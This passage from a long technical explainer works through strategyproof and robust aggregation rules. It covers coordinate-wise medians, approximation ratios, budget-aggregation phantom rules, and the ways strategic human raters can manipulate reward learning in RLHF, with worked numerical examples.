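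Strategyproof rules with unbounded influence can be very different from medians. For example, when two raters report points a and b in three dimensions, a rule can return the point nearest to a in a solid circular cone that has its tip at b and opens upwards, with sides that rise at 45 degrees. For the reports (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the outcome is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Swapping a and b never changes the outcome, so the rule is anonymous. It is also strategyproof, because each rater can obtain only the points in the other rater's cone, and an honest report yields the nearest of them. Because the cone is round, no choice of axes turns this into a coordinate-wise rule. The rule is not robust, because either rater can push the outcome upwards without limit.

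### How the proof works

The theorem does not assume that menus are boxes, or even that they are convex. The proof derives both facts in five steps.

1. **Menus are convex.** Recall that a unanimous, strategyproof rule must be continuous. If a menu had a dent, a report moving across the dent would make the nearest menu point jump from one side to the other. A continuous rule cannot jump, so each menu is convex, and the outcome is the projection of the rater's report onto it, meaning the single nearest point.
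2. **Two raters can be removed.** Fix the reports of n − 2 raters. There is exactly one point g such that, if either of the other two raters reports g, the outcome is g whatever the last rater reports. As the fixed reports vary, g defines a smaller strategyproof rule for n − 2 raters. For the median of five numbers, for example, g is the median of the three fixed numbers.
3. **The smaller rule's menus are boxes.** For three reports on such a menu, each pair determines a set of outcomes that a third rater could bring about. These sets behave like intervals, and the three of them share exactly one point, which is the outcome. Together with the nearest-point property, this forces a set of perpendicular axes on which the outcome is a coordinate-wise median. If the menu had a slanted edge, the original rule would have to return two different points for the same reports. Every edge must therefore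 be parallel to an axis.
4. **All the boxes share the same axes.** So far, the axes could turn when other raters change their reports. But a finite change in those reports moves the menu only a finite distance, so all menus must be unbounded in the same directions. If there is such a direction, the proof finds one that is an axis of every menu, splits it off and continues with one dimension fewer. If there is none, step 2 applies again and removes two more raters. The process ends with a line or with at most two raters, where a direct argument works.
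5. **The raters can be put back.** If the smaller rule uses rank k on some axis, the larger rule uses rank k + 1 on the same axis. The smaller rule's ranks run from 1 to n − 2, so the original rule's ranks run from 2 to n − 1.

Step 2 depends on each rater having bounded influence. The minimum rule has no suitable point g, because the last rater can always report something lower.

### What a designer can still choose

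The theorem rules out a large class of robust estimators, those that treat all directions alike, meaning that rotating all the reports rotates the outcome in the same way. *In two or more dimensions, with at least three raters, no such rule can meet all of Jia's conditions.* If one did, it would be a coordinate-wise rule on some axes, and rotating those axes would have to leave the rule unchanged. But turning the axes by 45 degrees moved the outcome for Ann, Ben and Cai from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

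Adding pairs of distant reports on opposite sides extends this example to any odd number of raters, because the two reports in each pair cancel on both sets of axes. When the number of raters n is even, a half-turn is enough, because it exchanges the k-th smallest report with the k-th largest, and these never have the same rank.

The geometric median treats all directions alike, so it is not strategyproof in more than one dimension. Minimum-diameter averaging and Multi-Krum, which filter reports by distance, fail for the same reason. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean depends on the axes, but the theorem excludes it too because it averages several reports instead of returning the one at a fixed rank.

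The designer still has to choose the axes and the ranks, and must fix the axes before seeing the reports. The principal components of the reports, the directions in which they vary most, rotate with the reports. Taking the median along each one therefore treats all directions alike, and a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. The designer can safely choose axes using knowledge from before the vote. Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite work by Gershkov and colleagues, who found that a well-chosen rotation of the axes can improve the outcome when the designer knows how ideal points are likely to be distributed.

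The ranks determine how robust the rule is. As on a line, rank k withstands

min(k − 1, n − k)

arbitrary reports, and a rule with several axes withstands only as many as its weakest axis. Suppose a company with 101 raters thinks that too little caution is worse than too much. It could take the 71st smallest report on caution and the median on detail. Honesty would still be every rater's best policy, but the rule would withstand only 30 arbitrary reports, compared with 50 if it used the median on both axes.

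The median is therefore the most robust rule in Jia's family. Its breakdown point is also the highest that any translation-equivariant rule can reach, so requiring strategyproofness does not lower that maximum.

### When the coordinates are linked

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for plain distance and for separable preferences, but it can fail when a rater's wishes on one coordinate depend on the outcome for another. Suppose two raters report (0, 0) and (2, 2), so the third rater's menu is the square with both coordinates in [0, 2]. The third rater's ideal point is (3, 1), and the cost of an outcome to this rater is

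a² + b² + 1.6ab,

where a and b are its deviations from the ideal point on caution and detail. The last term is negative when one deviation is positive and the other negative, so extra detail partly makes up for missing caution. Such a rater might think that a less cautious answer is acceptable if it explains the risks at greater length.

| Report | Outcome | Deviations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
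| (3, 1), the ideal point | (2, 1) | −1 and 0 | 1 |
| (3, 1.8) | (2, 1.8) | −1 and 0.8 | 0.36 |

The rater cannot get more than 2 on caution, so they benefit from asking for more detail than they ideally want. This preference violates the condition of Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti because the rater likes (2, 1) less than (2, 1.8), even though (2, 1) lies in the box between their ideal point and (2, 1.8).

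Border and Jordan proved that if raters may have any quadratic preferences with even small links between coordinates, the only unanimous, strategyproof rules are dictatorial, meaning that one fixed rater always gets their ideal point. A box works for separable preferences because the best point on each of its faces does not depend on how the rater weighs the coordinates. Once links are allowed, two raters with the same ideal point can have different best points on the same face, and a rule that uses only ideal points cannot give both their best point. Dictatorship has no robustness, since one bad report from the dictator decides the outcome.

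This impossibility concerns exact strategyproofness, and the coordinate-wise median loses little of it when the links are weak. Write the cost as a² + b² + 2ρab, with ρ between −1 and 1, and treat its square root as the rater's own measure of distance. In two dimensions, *misreporting to the coordinate-wise median never shrinks this distance by more than a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²).*

To see why, let a be the larger of the honest outcome's two deviations in absolute value. Because the menu is a box, every point on it deviates by at least a on that coordinate, so its cost is at least (1 − ρ²)a², even with the best possible value of the other coordinate. The honest outcome's cost is at most a², unless it is already the rater's best point on the menu. Its cost is therefore at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of the best point, and taking the square root gives the limit.

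| Strength of the link, ρ | Largest gain factor | Largest cut in the rater's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 3.20 | 69% |

The example above has ρ = 0.8 and reaches the limit exactly. Rescaling each coordinate separately turns any quadratic cost in two dimensions into this form and does not affect the clamps, so the limit also covers unequal weights. It holds for every set of reports, whereas the geometric median has no finite limit even for plain distance. But the limit is weak when ρ is close to 1 or −1, as it would be if two rating questions measured nearly the same thing.

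If all raters link the coordinates the same way, the designer can remove the problem by choosing different axes. The cost in the example equals 1.8u² + 0.2v², where u is (a + b)/√2 and v is (a − b)/√2. The rater's preference is therefore separable on axes turned by 45 degrees, so the median along those axes is strategyproof for them. An honest report of (3, 1) then gives (2, 2), at a cost of 0.4.

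Raters with different links may need different axes, in which case no single rule suits everyone exactly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found the same problem with the skewed geometric median.

Some rules remain strategyproof even for certain preferences outside the separable family. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) determines the largest set of preferences for which each generalized median scheme is strategyproof. These preferences satisfy a qualified form of single-peakedness that depends on how the scheme distributes power among the raters. A rule that ignores all reports is strategyproof for any preferences, and the more a rule responds to reports, the more its strategyproofness depends on the raters' preferences.

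## What the coordinate-wise median gives up

Suppose three raters each divide the weight in a chatbot's overall score among accuracy, brevity and politeness. Each wants all the weight on a different criterion, so they report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each criterion gets a 0 from two of the three raters, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). This outcome is unusable because the weights have to sum to 1.

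The outcome is poor even if it can be any three numbers. It lies outside the triangle that the reports span, at distance 1 from each rater's ideal point. If all three raters reported (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the outcome would be that point, which is only √(2/3), or about 0.816, from each ideal point. The raters can therefore all gain by lying together, although none can gain by lying alone, so the coordinate-wise median is not group strategyproof. The geometric median returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the honest reports.

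### Raters who trade votes

In the plane, with an odd number of raters, the coordinate-wise median is Pareto efficient, so the raters can never all gain, but a smaller group can still gain by coordinating their reports. Suppose five raters have the ideal points (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for caution and detail. If all five report honestly, the outcome is (0, 0), which is 1 away from the ideal points of the last two raters. If those two both report (0.5, 0.5) instead, that becomes the outcome, and each is only 0.71 away. The first of them accepts some unwanted detail in return for more caution, and the second does the reverse. The total distance for all five rises from 4.83 to 4.95, so the other three together lose more than the pair gains.

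No reasonable rule prevents such trades. Tang, Yu and Zhao (2020), in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, proved the following theorem, which Bordes and colleagues had already proved for straight-line distance:

*If raters care about straight-line distance in two or more dimensions and any point can be the outcome, every deterministic, unanimous, group-strategyproof rule is a dictatorship.*

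For two raters who report a and b, the argument is short.

1. The outcome lies on the segment between a and b. For any outcome off the segment, some point on it is closer to both raters. If both reported that point, unanimity would make it the outcome.
2. Fix b. A unanimous, strategyproof rule returns the point of a convex menu nearest to a. This point lies on the straight path from a to b, for every a, only if the menu is a ball centred on b. The ball may be the single point b or the whole space.
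3. By the same reasoning, the other rater's menu is a ball centred on a. If both radii were positive and finite, they would have to add up to the distance between a and b whenever the reports are far apart. Now move b a small step north. Its distance to an a far to the north shrinks, and its distance to an a far to the south grows. The radius around b would have to shrink and grow at once.
4. One menu is therefore the whole space, and the rater who has it is a dictator.

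On a line, step 2 does not limit the menu in this way. In any interval that contains b, the nearest point to a lies between a and b, so the median is still possible. For more than two raters, Tang and colleagues first treat two blocs as two raters, then show by induction that the dictatorial bloc can be narrowed to one person.

A dictatorship can make the total distance n − 1 times as large as necessary, so group strategyproofness is not nearly worth the loss. The theorem is also no reason to prefer the geometric median, which is not group strategyproof either. Under the coordinate-wise median, a minority of raters can gain only a limited amount by trading votes, because they cannot move any coordinate outside the range of the other raters' reports.

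### The extra total distance

By definition, the geometric median minimizes the total distance to the reports. The usual measure of another rule's loss is its approximation ratio. This is the total distance from the rule's outcome to the ideal points, divided by the smallest possible total, in the worst case.

For Ann, Ben and Cai the two totals were 2 and 1.93, a ratio of 1.04. The worst case for three raters in the plane has reports (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, and the geometric median is (0, 1), with a total of 4.47. The ratio is √5/2, or about 1.12. Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that for any odd number n of raters in the plane the approximation ratio is

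√2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1).

This worst-case ratio is about 1.20 for five raters and 1.40 for 101, and it approaches √2 ≈ 1.41 as the number of raters grows. The proof repeatedly moves a report straight towards the geometric median, stopping before the coordinate-wise median changes. Each move lowers the smallest possible total distance by the length of the move and lowers the coordinate-wise median's total by at most that much, so the ratio cannot fall. To find the worst case, it is then enough to check lists of reports with a very simple shape.

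With an even number of raters, the coordinate-wise median's average distance from the reports can be exactly √2 times the smallest possible. If half the raters report (1, 0) and half report (0, 1), taking the lower of the two middle values on each axis gives (0, 0), which is at distance 1 from every report. Any point on the segment between the two reported points has an average distance of only 0.71.

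In d dimensions, the ratio is at most √d. The proof uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. It is never smaller than the straight-line distance and never more than √d times as large. The coordinate-wise median minimizes the total L1 distance because it minimizes each coordinate's share separately. Its total straight-line distance is therefore at most its total L1 distance, which is at most the geometric median's total L1 distance. That is at most √d times the geometric median's total straight-line distance, which is the smallest possible.

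For 100 coordinates this bound is 10, but Gravin and Jia showed that the ratio is at most √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, in every dimension. They also constructed reports for which the ratio approaches this limit as the number of coordinates grows. In their construction, about 42 percent of raters report 1 on every question. Each of the others reports about 3.15 on 13 percent of the questions and 0 on the rest, with the high answers spread evenly over the questions. Exactly half of the reports on each question are 0, so the rule returns 0 everywhere, although an outcome of 1 everywhere would make the total distance about 35 percent smaller.

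These are worst cases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that if the reports are symmetric about a point, the mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return that point.

### Why no other anonymous rule does better

Jia proved that, for three or more raters and in any finite dimension, no deterministic, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a smaller approximation ratio than the coordinate-wise median.

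1. Shifting all reports a long way in a suitable direction, applying the rule and shifting the outcome back gives, in the limit, a translation-equivariant rule whose ratio is no larger.
2. A ratio this small also bounds each rater's influence. By Jia's characterization, the new rule must return the report of a fixed rank on each of a fixed set of axes.
3. Reverse the direction of one axis. The k-th smallest report becomes the k-th largest, so the rule now uses rank n + 1 − k on that axis. Distances are unchanged, and so is the approximation ratio.
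4. Reversing every possible combination of axes gives 2^d rules. For any list of reports, their outcomes are the corners of a box that contains the coordinate-wise median, because the middle rank lies between k and n + 1 − k.
5. Total distance is a convex function of the outcome, so at the median it is no larger than at the worst corner. The median's ratio is therefore no larger than that of the supposedly better rule, which is a contradiction.

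Treating raters unequally can help a small panel. Suppose four raters report (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Taking the lower middle report on each axis gives (0, 0, 0), whose total distance to the reports is 7.73. The geometric median is (1, 1, 1), with a total of 5.20, so the ratio of the two totals is about 1.49. Jia shows that counting one designated rater's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio for four raters to √2, or about 1.41. This advantage disappears as the number of raters grows.

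### Who gains from the choice of axes

The coordinate-wise median depends on the axes, so whoever picks them can favour some raters over others. Suppose three raters honestly report the ideal points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Anticlockwise turn of the axes | Outcome | Distance to (−1, 0) | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13.3 degrees | (0.17, 0.28) | 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
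| −13.3 degrees | (−0.17, 0.28) | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| 45 degrees | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

Each rater would choose a different turn. The second rater does best with a turn of 13.3 degrees, the first with 13.3 degrees in the opposite direction, and the third with 45 degrees, which gives them their ideal point.

The questions in a questionnaire determine the axes. A company can ask raters about caution and detail separately, or it can ask how much to add in total and how to balance the two. Someone who can guess the answers in advance could pick the version that gives the result they prefer, without falsifying any reports. Letting the raters vote on the axes would not solve the problem, because the axes must not depend on the reports.

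A designer can instead draw the axes at random, independently of the reports. Every draw gives a strategyproof rule, so raters have no reason to lie whether or not they know the draw. Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, proved that in the plane this lowers the approximation ratio for expected total distance from √2 to exactly 4/π, about 1.27.

The upper limit follows from the earlier argument about L1 distance. A vector of length 1 at angle θ to the first axis has L1 length |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which lies between 1 and √2 and averages 4/π over all angles. For each draw of the axes, the coordinate-wise median's total straight-line distance is at most the geometric median's total L1 distance along those axes. Averaged over all draws, that L1 distance is 4/π times the geometric median's total straight-line distance, which is the smallest possible.

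Picking one rater's report at random is no better. If the reports are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the centre is at distance 1 from each, while any report on the circle is at an average distance of about 4/π from the reports. Barak uses this example to show that in the plane, no rule restricted to the reported points can guarantee an average distance less than 4/π times the smallest possible.

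Random axes may gain little over fixed axes in high dimensions, where Barak places their ratio between about 1.41 and 1.547. The benefit also depends on how the designer adds up distances. Random axes do not improve the worst case if large distances count extra, as in a root-mean-square, according to *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost* (2026). For measures between the plain total and the root-mean-square, Song (2026), in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, derived the exact ratio, which lies between 4/π and √2.

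Song adds that a guarantee about the expected total gives little information about how much one rater's outcome varies with the draw. Groups of raters can also still trade votes. Tang and colleagues proved that the outcome of any unanimous, translation-equivariant and group strategyproof lottery always lies between the reports of two fixed raters. Random axes do not have this property when there are three or more raters.

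### Outcomes that must sum to 1

When raters divide up a fixed total, rescaling the medians to sum to that total does not preserve strategyproofness. Suppose two raters report (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and a third wants (0.3, 0.7, 0). If all three report honestly, the medians are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, which rescale to about (0.23, 0.38, 0.38). If the third rater instead reports (0.5, 0.5, 0), all three medians are 0.5 and the outcome is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is closer to that rater's ideal point in both L1 and straight-line distance. For the three single-minded raters at the start, rescaling is impossible because the medians sum to zero.

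*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) solves the problem with phantoms that move. A moving-phantom rule adds n + 1 phantoms to the n reports on every criterion. All the phantoms start at 0 and rise on a schedule that the designer fixes in advance and uses for every criterion. The medians rise with them, and the rule stops when the medians sum to 1.

In the independent markets version, the phantoms at time t are at 0, t, 2t, ..., nt, each capped at 1. With the three single-minded raters, each criterion has the reports 1, 0 and 0 and the phantoms 0, t, 2t and 3t. The median of these seven numbers is t. The medians sum to 1 when t is 1/3, so the outcome is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

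*Every moving-phantom rule is strategyproof if raters care about L1 distance*, the total amount by which the weights differ from their ideal. We can split the effect of a lie into two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay where they stopped after the honest report. Each criterion then has an ordinary phantom median, so the lie either leaves its weight unchanged or moves it away from the rater's ideal. These movements increase the L1 distance by their sum, S. The weights may no longer sum to 1, so in the second step the phantoms rise or fall until they do. This shifts the weights in one direction by at most S in total, so it can't reduce the L1 distance by more than the first step increased it.

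The last step fails with straight-line distance, because one large deviation gives a larger distance than two small ones with the same sum. Suppose two raters want (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and the rule is independent markets.

| First rater's report | Outcome | L1 distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the ideal point | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.141 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.20 | 0.122 |

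The independent markets rule can also reward misreporting by raters who care about ratios. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who judge an outcome by the criterion that gets the smallest fraction of the weight they wanted for it. Suppose one rater wants (0.8, 0.2, 0) and another wants (0.8, 0, 0.2). The rule returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which gives the first rater 75 percent of the desired weight on the first criterion. If that rater instead reports (0.82, 0.18, 0), the rule returns (0.62, 0.18, 0.2), and the smallest fraction rises to 77.5 percent.

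For raters of this kind, Brandt and colleagues recommend the outcome that maximizes the product of all raters' smallest fractions. This rule is even group strategyproof, which no acceptable rule can be under straight-line distance. The guarantees a designer can make therefore depend heavily on which departures from their ideal points raters mind, and that can't be learned from a list of the points alone.

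Moving-phantom rules also involve a tradeoff between efficiency and representing minorities. Suppose three of five raters want all the weight on accuracy and two want it all on brevity. The version that minimizes total L1 distance returns (1, 0, 0), while independent markets returns (0.6, 0.4, 0). A rule is called proportional if, whenever each rater wants all the weight on a single criterion, it weights each criterion by the share of raters who want it. Independent markets is proportional but not efficient. In the earlier example with two raters, both wanted 0.8 for the first criterion and it got 0.6. Brandt and colleagues proved that with more than two criteria and L1 preferences, no rule can be strategyproof, efficient and proportional at once.

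*Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much total satisfaction raters can lose when a rule must be proportional. It measures a rater's satisfaction by the overlap between the outcome and the rater's ideal division. With m criteria, the largest possible total overlap can be (√m + 1)/2 times what any proportional rule achieves, which is 1.37 times for three criteria and twice for nine. The paper's moving-phantom rule never does worse than this, and on every list of reports it does at least as well as any other proportional moving-phantom rule. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) discusses strategyproof rules outside the moving-phantom family, but Cembrano and colleagues note that the anonymous and neutral ones found so far are not proportional.

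### Errors that add up over many coordinates

The coordinate-wise median also becomes less accurate as the number of coordinates, d, grows, and so does the geometric median. Suppose there are very many raters, 10 percent of all reports are bad, and the honest reports have independent, normally distributed coordinates with standard deviation 1. The bad raters do the most damage to the coordinate-wise median by reporting very high numbers on every coordinate. The median on each coordinate is then the value that 5/9 of the honest reports fall below, which is 0.14 above the honest centre. Over all d coordinates, this puts the outcome 0.14·√d from the honest centre.

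The geometric median does slightly better. In high dimensions, nearly every honest report is about √d from the centre. If the outcome moves a distance z towards the bad reports, each honest report pulls it back with a force of about z/√d. The honest 90 percent balance the bad 10 percent when 0.9·z/√d is about 0.1, so z is about 0.11·√d.

| Number of coordinates | Error of the coordinate-wise median | Error of the geometric median |
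|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 11 |

The error on each question stays small, and the outcome remains much closer to the honest centre than a typical rater is. The growth is harmless for a questionnaire with a handful of ratings. It is more serious when the reports are proposed changes to a model with millions of parameters, because small errors in the same direction can add up to a large change in the model's behaviour.

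Filters from robust statistics can avoid the growth if the designer knows roughly how much honest reports vary and has many more reports than coordinates. Such a filter finds the direction in which the reports vary most. If they vary more than honest reports should, it removes the most extreme ones in that direction and repeats the check. Once the reports don't vary too much in any direction, it averages those that remain. The filter works because bad reports that shift the average must also increase the variance in the direction of the shift. In the example, if the filter keeps every honest report and the final variance is at most 2 in every direction, the remaining bad reports can shift the average by at most 0.35, whatever the number of coordinates.

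This filter, like the others that average the reports they accept, is not strategyproof, because a rater can gain by exaggerating within the accepted range.

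## Learning a reward from raters' comparisons

So far the raters have reported vectors. AI developers more often show a rater two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model on the choices. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) describes its aim as learning or fine-tuning a policy from people's preferences when nobody knows the true reward. A policy is the answer the model gives to each prompt, or the probability of each possible answer. A reward is a formula that scores answers. The developer fits one so that the answers raters chose tend to score higher, then trains the policy to produce answers that score highly.

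Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when raters compare answers with an eye to the final policy. In their model, each answer has a known list φ of d features, such as caution and detail. Rater i has a vector of weights θᵢ and values an answer at θᵢ·φ, the sum of each weight times the matching feature. The rater chooses answer A over answer B with probability

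1/(1 + exp(θᵢ·φ(B) − θᵢ·φ(A))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two equally good answers each win half the time, and an answer that is better by one point wins 73 percent of the time. There are k raters, and each makes n comparisons. Rater i's payoff from a policy is θᵢ·z, where z is the list of average features of the policy's answers. Welfare is the average payoff of all k raters.

The model assumes that raters care what the AI does. Paid raters may care more about finishing quickly. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, therefore models raters who choose both how much effort to put in and whether to be truthful.

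### Why a strategyproof median is not enough

A developer could fit weights for each rater, take the coordinate-wise median of the weights and train the policy that scores highest under that median. If raters wanted the median to be close to their own weights, they would do best to report honestly. Hao and Duan assume that raters care about the estimated reward in this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that raters care about the policy, and a rater may prefer the policy that comes from a median further from their own weights.

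Suppose the model can give answer A, with features (1/2, 1/2) for caution and detail, or answer B, with features (3/4, 0). Ivy's weights on these features are (1, 0.4), Jon's are (0.6, 0) and Kim's are (0, 1). Ivy slightly prefers B, because B is worth 0.75 to her and A is worth 0.70.

| Ivy's report | Median weights | Distance from Ivy's true weights | Median's score for A and B | Answer | Ivy's payoff |
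|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4), her true weights | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.45 | A | 0.70 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.57 | 0.30 and 0.45 | B | 0.75 |

Ivy's lie moves the median away from her weights but still gets her the answer she prefers. The clamp argument for the coordinate-wise median is about distance, so it does not apply here.

### How one rater can change the policy

Averaging the weights is easier to manipulate. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that fits weights for each rater and maximizes a cautious estimate of average payoff. With enough data, it maximizes the average itself. Suppose the model can again give answer A or answer B, and two raters have true weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both report honestly, A's total payoff is 1 and B's is 3/4, so the method picks A and the first rater gets 1/2. If the first rater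 instead reports (1, −1), A's total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so the method picks B. The first rater's true payoff rises to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

The first rater does not care about detail but pretends to dislike it to cancel the second rater's wish for detail. When comparing A and B, the first rater lies by choosing B 68 percent of the time instead of 56 percent. Rescaling every report to length 1 would not prevent this, because B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

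The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the payoff of the worst-off rater. If the second rater's weights are (1/2, 1/2), answer A gives both raters 1/2, while answer B gives the first rater 3/4 and the second 3/8, so the method picks A. If the first rater reports (1, −1), A appears to give that rater 0, and the method switches to B.

One strategic rater can also destroy almost all the welfare under Pessimistic Social Welfare. Suppose weight vectors have length at most 1, and 100 raters care only about helpfulness, each with a weight of 0.01. One more rater cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. The first answer has helpfulness 0.9999. The second has humour 0.01 and rhyme 0.99995, though nobody cares about rhyme. If the last rater claims to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 1, the second answer wins with a reported total payoff of 0.99995, against 0.9999 for the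 first. The true total payoff falls from about 1 to 0.01, and the liar gains 0.01.

This example works only if one rater may submit a report that weighs at least as much as those of the 100 other raters combined. If the developer rescaled every report to length 1, the 100 would easily outweigh the liar. The result is a good reason to limit any one rater's influence, but we can infer little from it about how much damage a typical rater could do.

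### The price of exact strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a limit that no amount of data removes:

*With k raters, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case.*

For methods that do not randomize, the proof turns RLHF into an election.

1. Take a single prompt with at least four possible answers, and give each answer a feature of its own. Raters' weights can then express any ranking of the answers.
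2. Let each rater's weight be 1 for their favourite answer, just under 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest.
3. A strategyproof RLHF method is now a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule is a dictatorship if three or more answers can win.
4. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and everyone else's favourite is the dictator's second choice. The dictator's favourite has a total payoff of about 1, while the other answer's total is about k.
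5. If only one or two answers can ever win, all raters may agree that two other answers are the best. Welfare is then close to 0.

Step 1 allows raters to rank the outcomes in any order. The coordinate-wise median loses far less when raters care about distance from an ideal point, because that rules out most of these rankings.

The extension to randomized methods is less secure. In the hard case, each rater has a private favourite, and all raters share a second choice from a long list of candidates. Any dictator, even one drawn at random, picks a private favourite with a total payoff of about 1, while the shared choice has a total payoff of about k. A rule that can only return one of two fixed answers will usually miss the shared choice because the list is long. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of these two kinds of rule. But a rule that draws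 a rater at random and tosses a coin between that rater's top two choices is also strategyproof, and it would return the shared choice half the time. This rule fails too if each rater has many private favourites ahead of the shared choice, but the proof does not cover every other lottery.

### A median of fitted weights

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive for raters to lie and restrict which policies are possible. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps.

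1. For each rater separately, find the weights that make the rater's n choices most probable.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set, an ellipsoid that very probably contains the weights behind the rater's choices. Its size shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and it is longest in directions that the rater's comparisons hardly tested.
3. Pick one vector from each rater's confidence set and take the coordinate-wise median. Doing this for every possible pick gives a whole set of medians.
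4. Score each policy by the lowest payoff that any of these medians assigns to it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step is the pessimistic one, and it keeps the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

The incentive guarantee requires the possible lists of average features to form a box. Suppose a policy can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1, regardless of the others, and the developer knows the reported weights exactly. The best policy for the median weights then sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The method is exactly strategyproof because a rater who wants more of a feature cannot gain by reporting a negative weight for it, and a vote on one feature never affects another.

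Ivy could gain because her policies did not form a box. The model could only give A, B or a mixture of the two, so more caution always meant less detail, and she gave up detail to get caution. If the model could have combined any caution up to 3/4 with any detail up to 1/2, her honest report would have given her the maximum of both. The policies in the election behind the 1/k bound don't form a box either, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely.

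When the developer has to estimate the weights, the uncertainty gives raters some incentive to exaggerate. Suppose three raters have weights 0.5, 0.1 and −1 on a single feature, and each confidence set extends 0.15 either way. The possible medians run from −0.05 to 0.25. The pessimistic policy sets the feature to 0, because any other setting might have a negative payoff. If the middle rater reports 0.3 instead of 0.1, the possible medians run from 0.15 to 0.45, and the policy sets the feature to 1, which raises that rater's payoff from 0 to 0.1.

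The general limit on such gains is

C·κᵢ·√((d + log(k/δ))/n),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a constant C. Four times as many comparisons halve it. The factor κᵢ is large if some policy relies on features that rater i's comparisons hardly tested. Guarantees for honest data usually need good coverage of the best policy only, but a lie might lead to any policy, so this one needs coverage of them all. The rater cannot influence κᵢ, which depends on the pairs of answers the developer chose and not on the rater's choices between them.

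The constant can be large because it contains a factor that grows roughly exponentially with the largest possible reward. The factor is about 150 when that reward is 5. Raters with very strong preferences choose the same way almost every time, so it is hard to tell from their choices how strong the preferences are.

If all raters are honest, the average payoff falls short of the best possible by at most

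C₁·√(d·log(k/δ)/k) + C₂·k·κ\*·√((d + log(k/δ))/n),

where κ\* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is for the gap between the median and the mean of the raters' weights, and the second is for estimation error. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for tasks in which the model takes several steps.

The second term grows with the number of raters, so with ten times as many raters, each would have to make about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the term the same size. This growth may be an artefact of the proof, which replaces the raters' estimates with their true weights one at a time and adds up the shifts in the median. The median of a list of numbers never moves further than the largest change in any one entry. Using this fact instead replaces the factor k with one that depends on the number of features and on the direction that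 the comparisons cover worst.

### Which raters the median serves well

Kleine Buening and colleagues derive the first term of the welfare bound from a lemma that applies when raters' weights are drawn independently from one thin-tailed distribution. The lemma states that the distance between the coordinate-wise median and the mean shrinks in proportion to √(d/k). This is false for some such distributions. Suppose 60 percent of raters give jokes a weight of 1 and 40 percent give them a weight of −2. The mean is −0.2, but the median is 1 in any large group of raters. The lemma's proof works only if fewer than half the raters are above the mean by any given margin, and here 60 percent are above it by 1.2.

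The lemma can hold if the distribution's median equals its mean on every feature, as it does for a bell curve. A weaker condition is enough to maximize welfare when the policies form a box that is symmetric about 0. Only the sign of each median then matters, so with exact weights the method maximizes welfare whenever the median and the mean have the same sign on every feature. Two camps with weights 1 and −1 meet this condition even though the median is always far from the mean, because the larger camp determines both signs.

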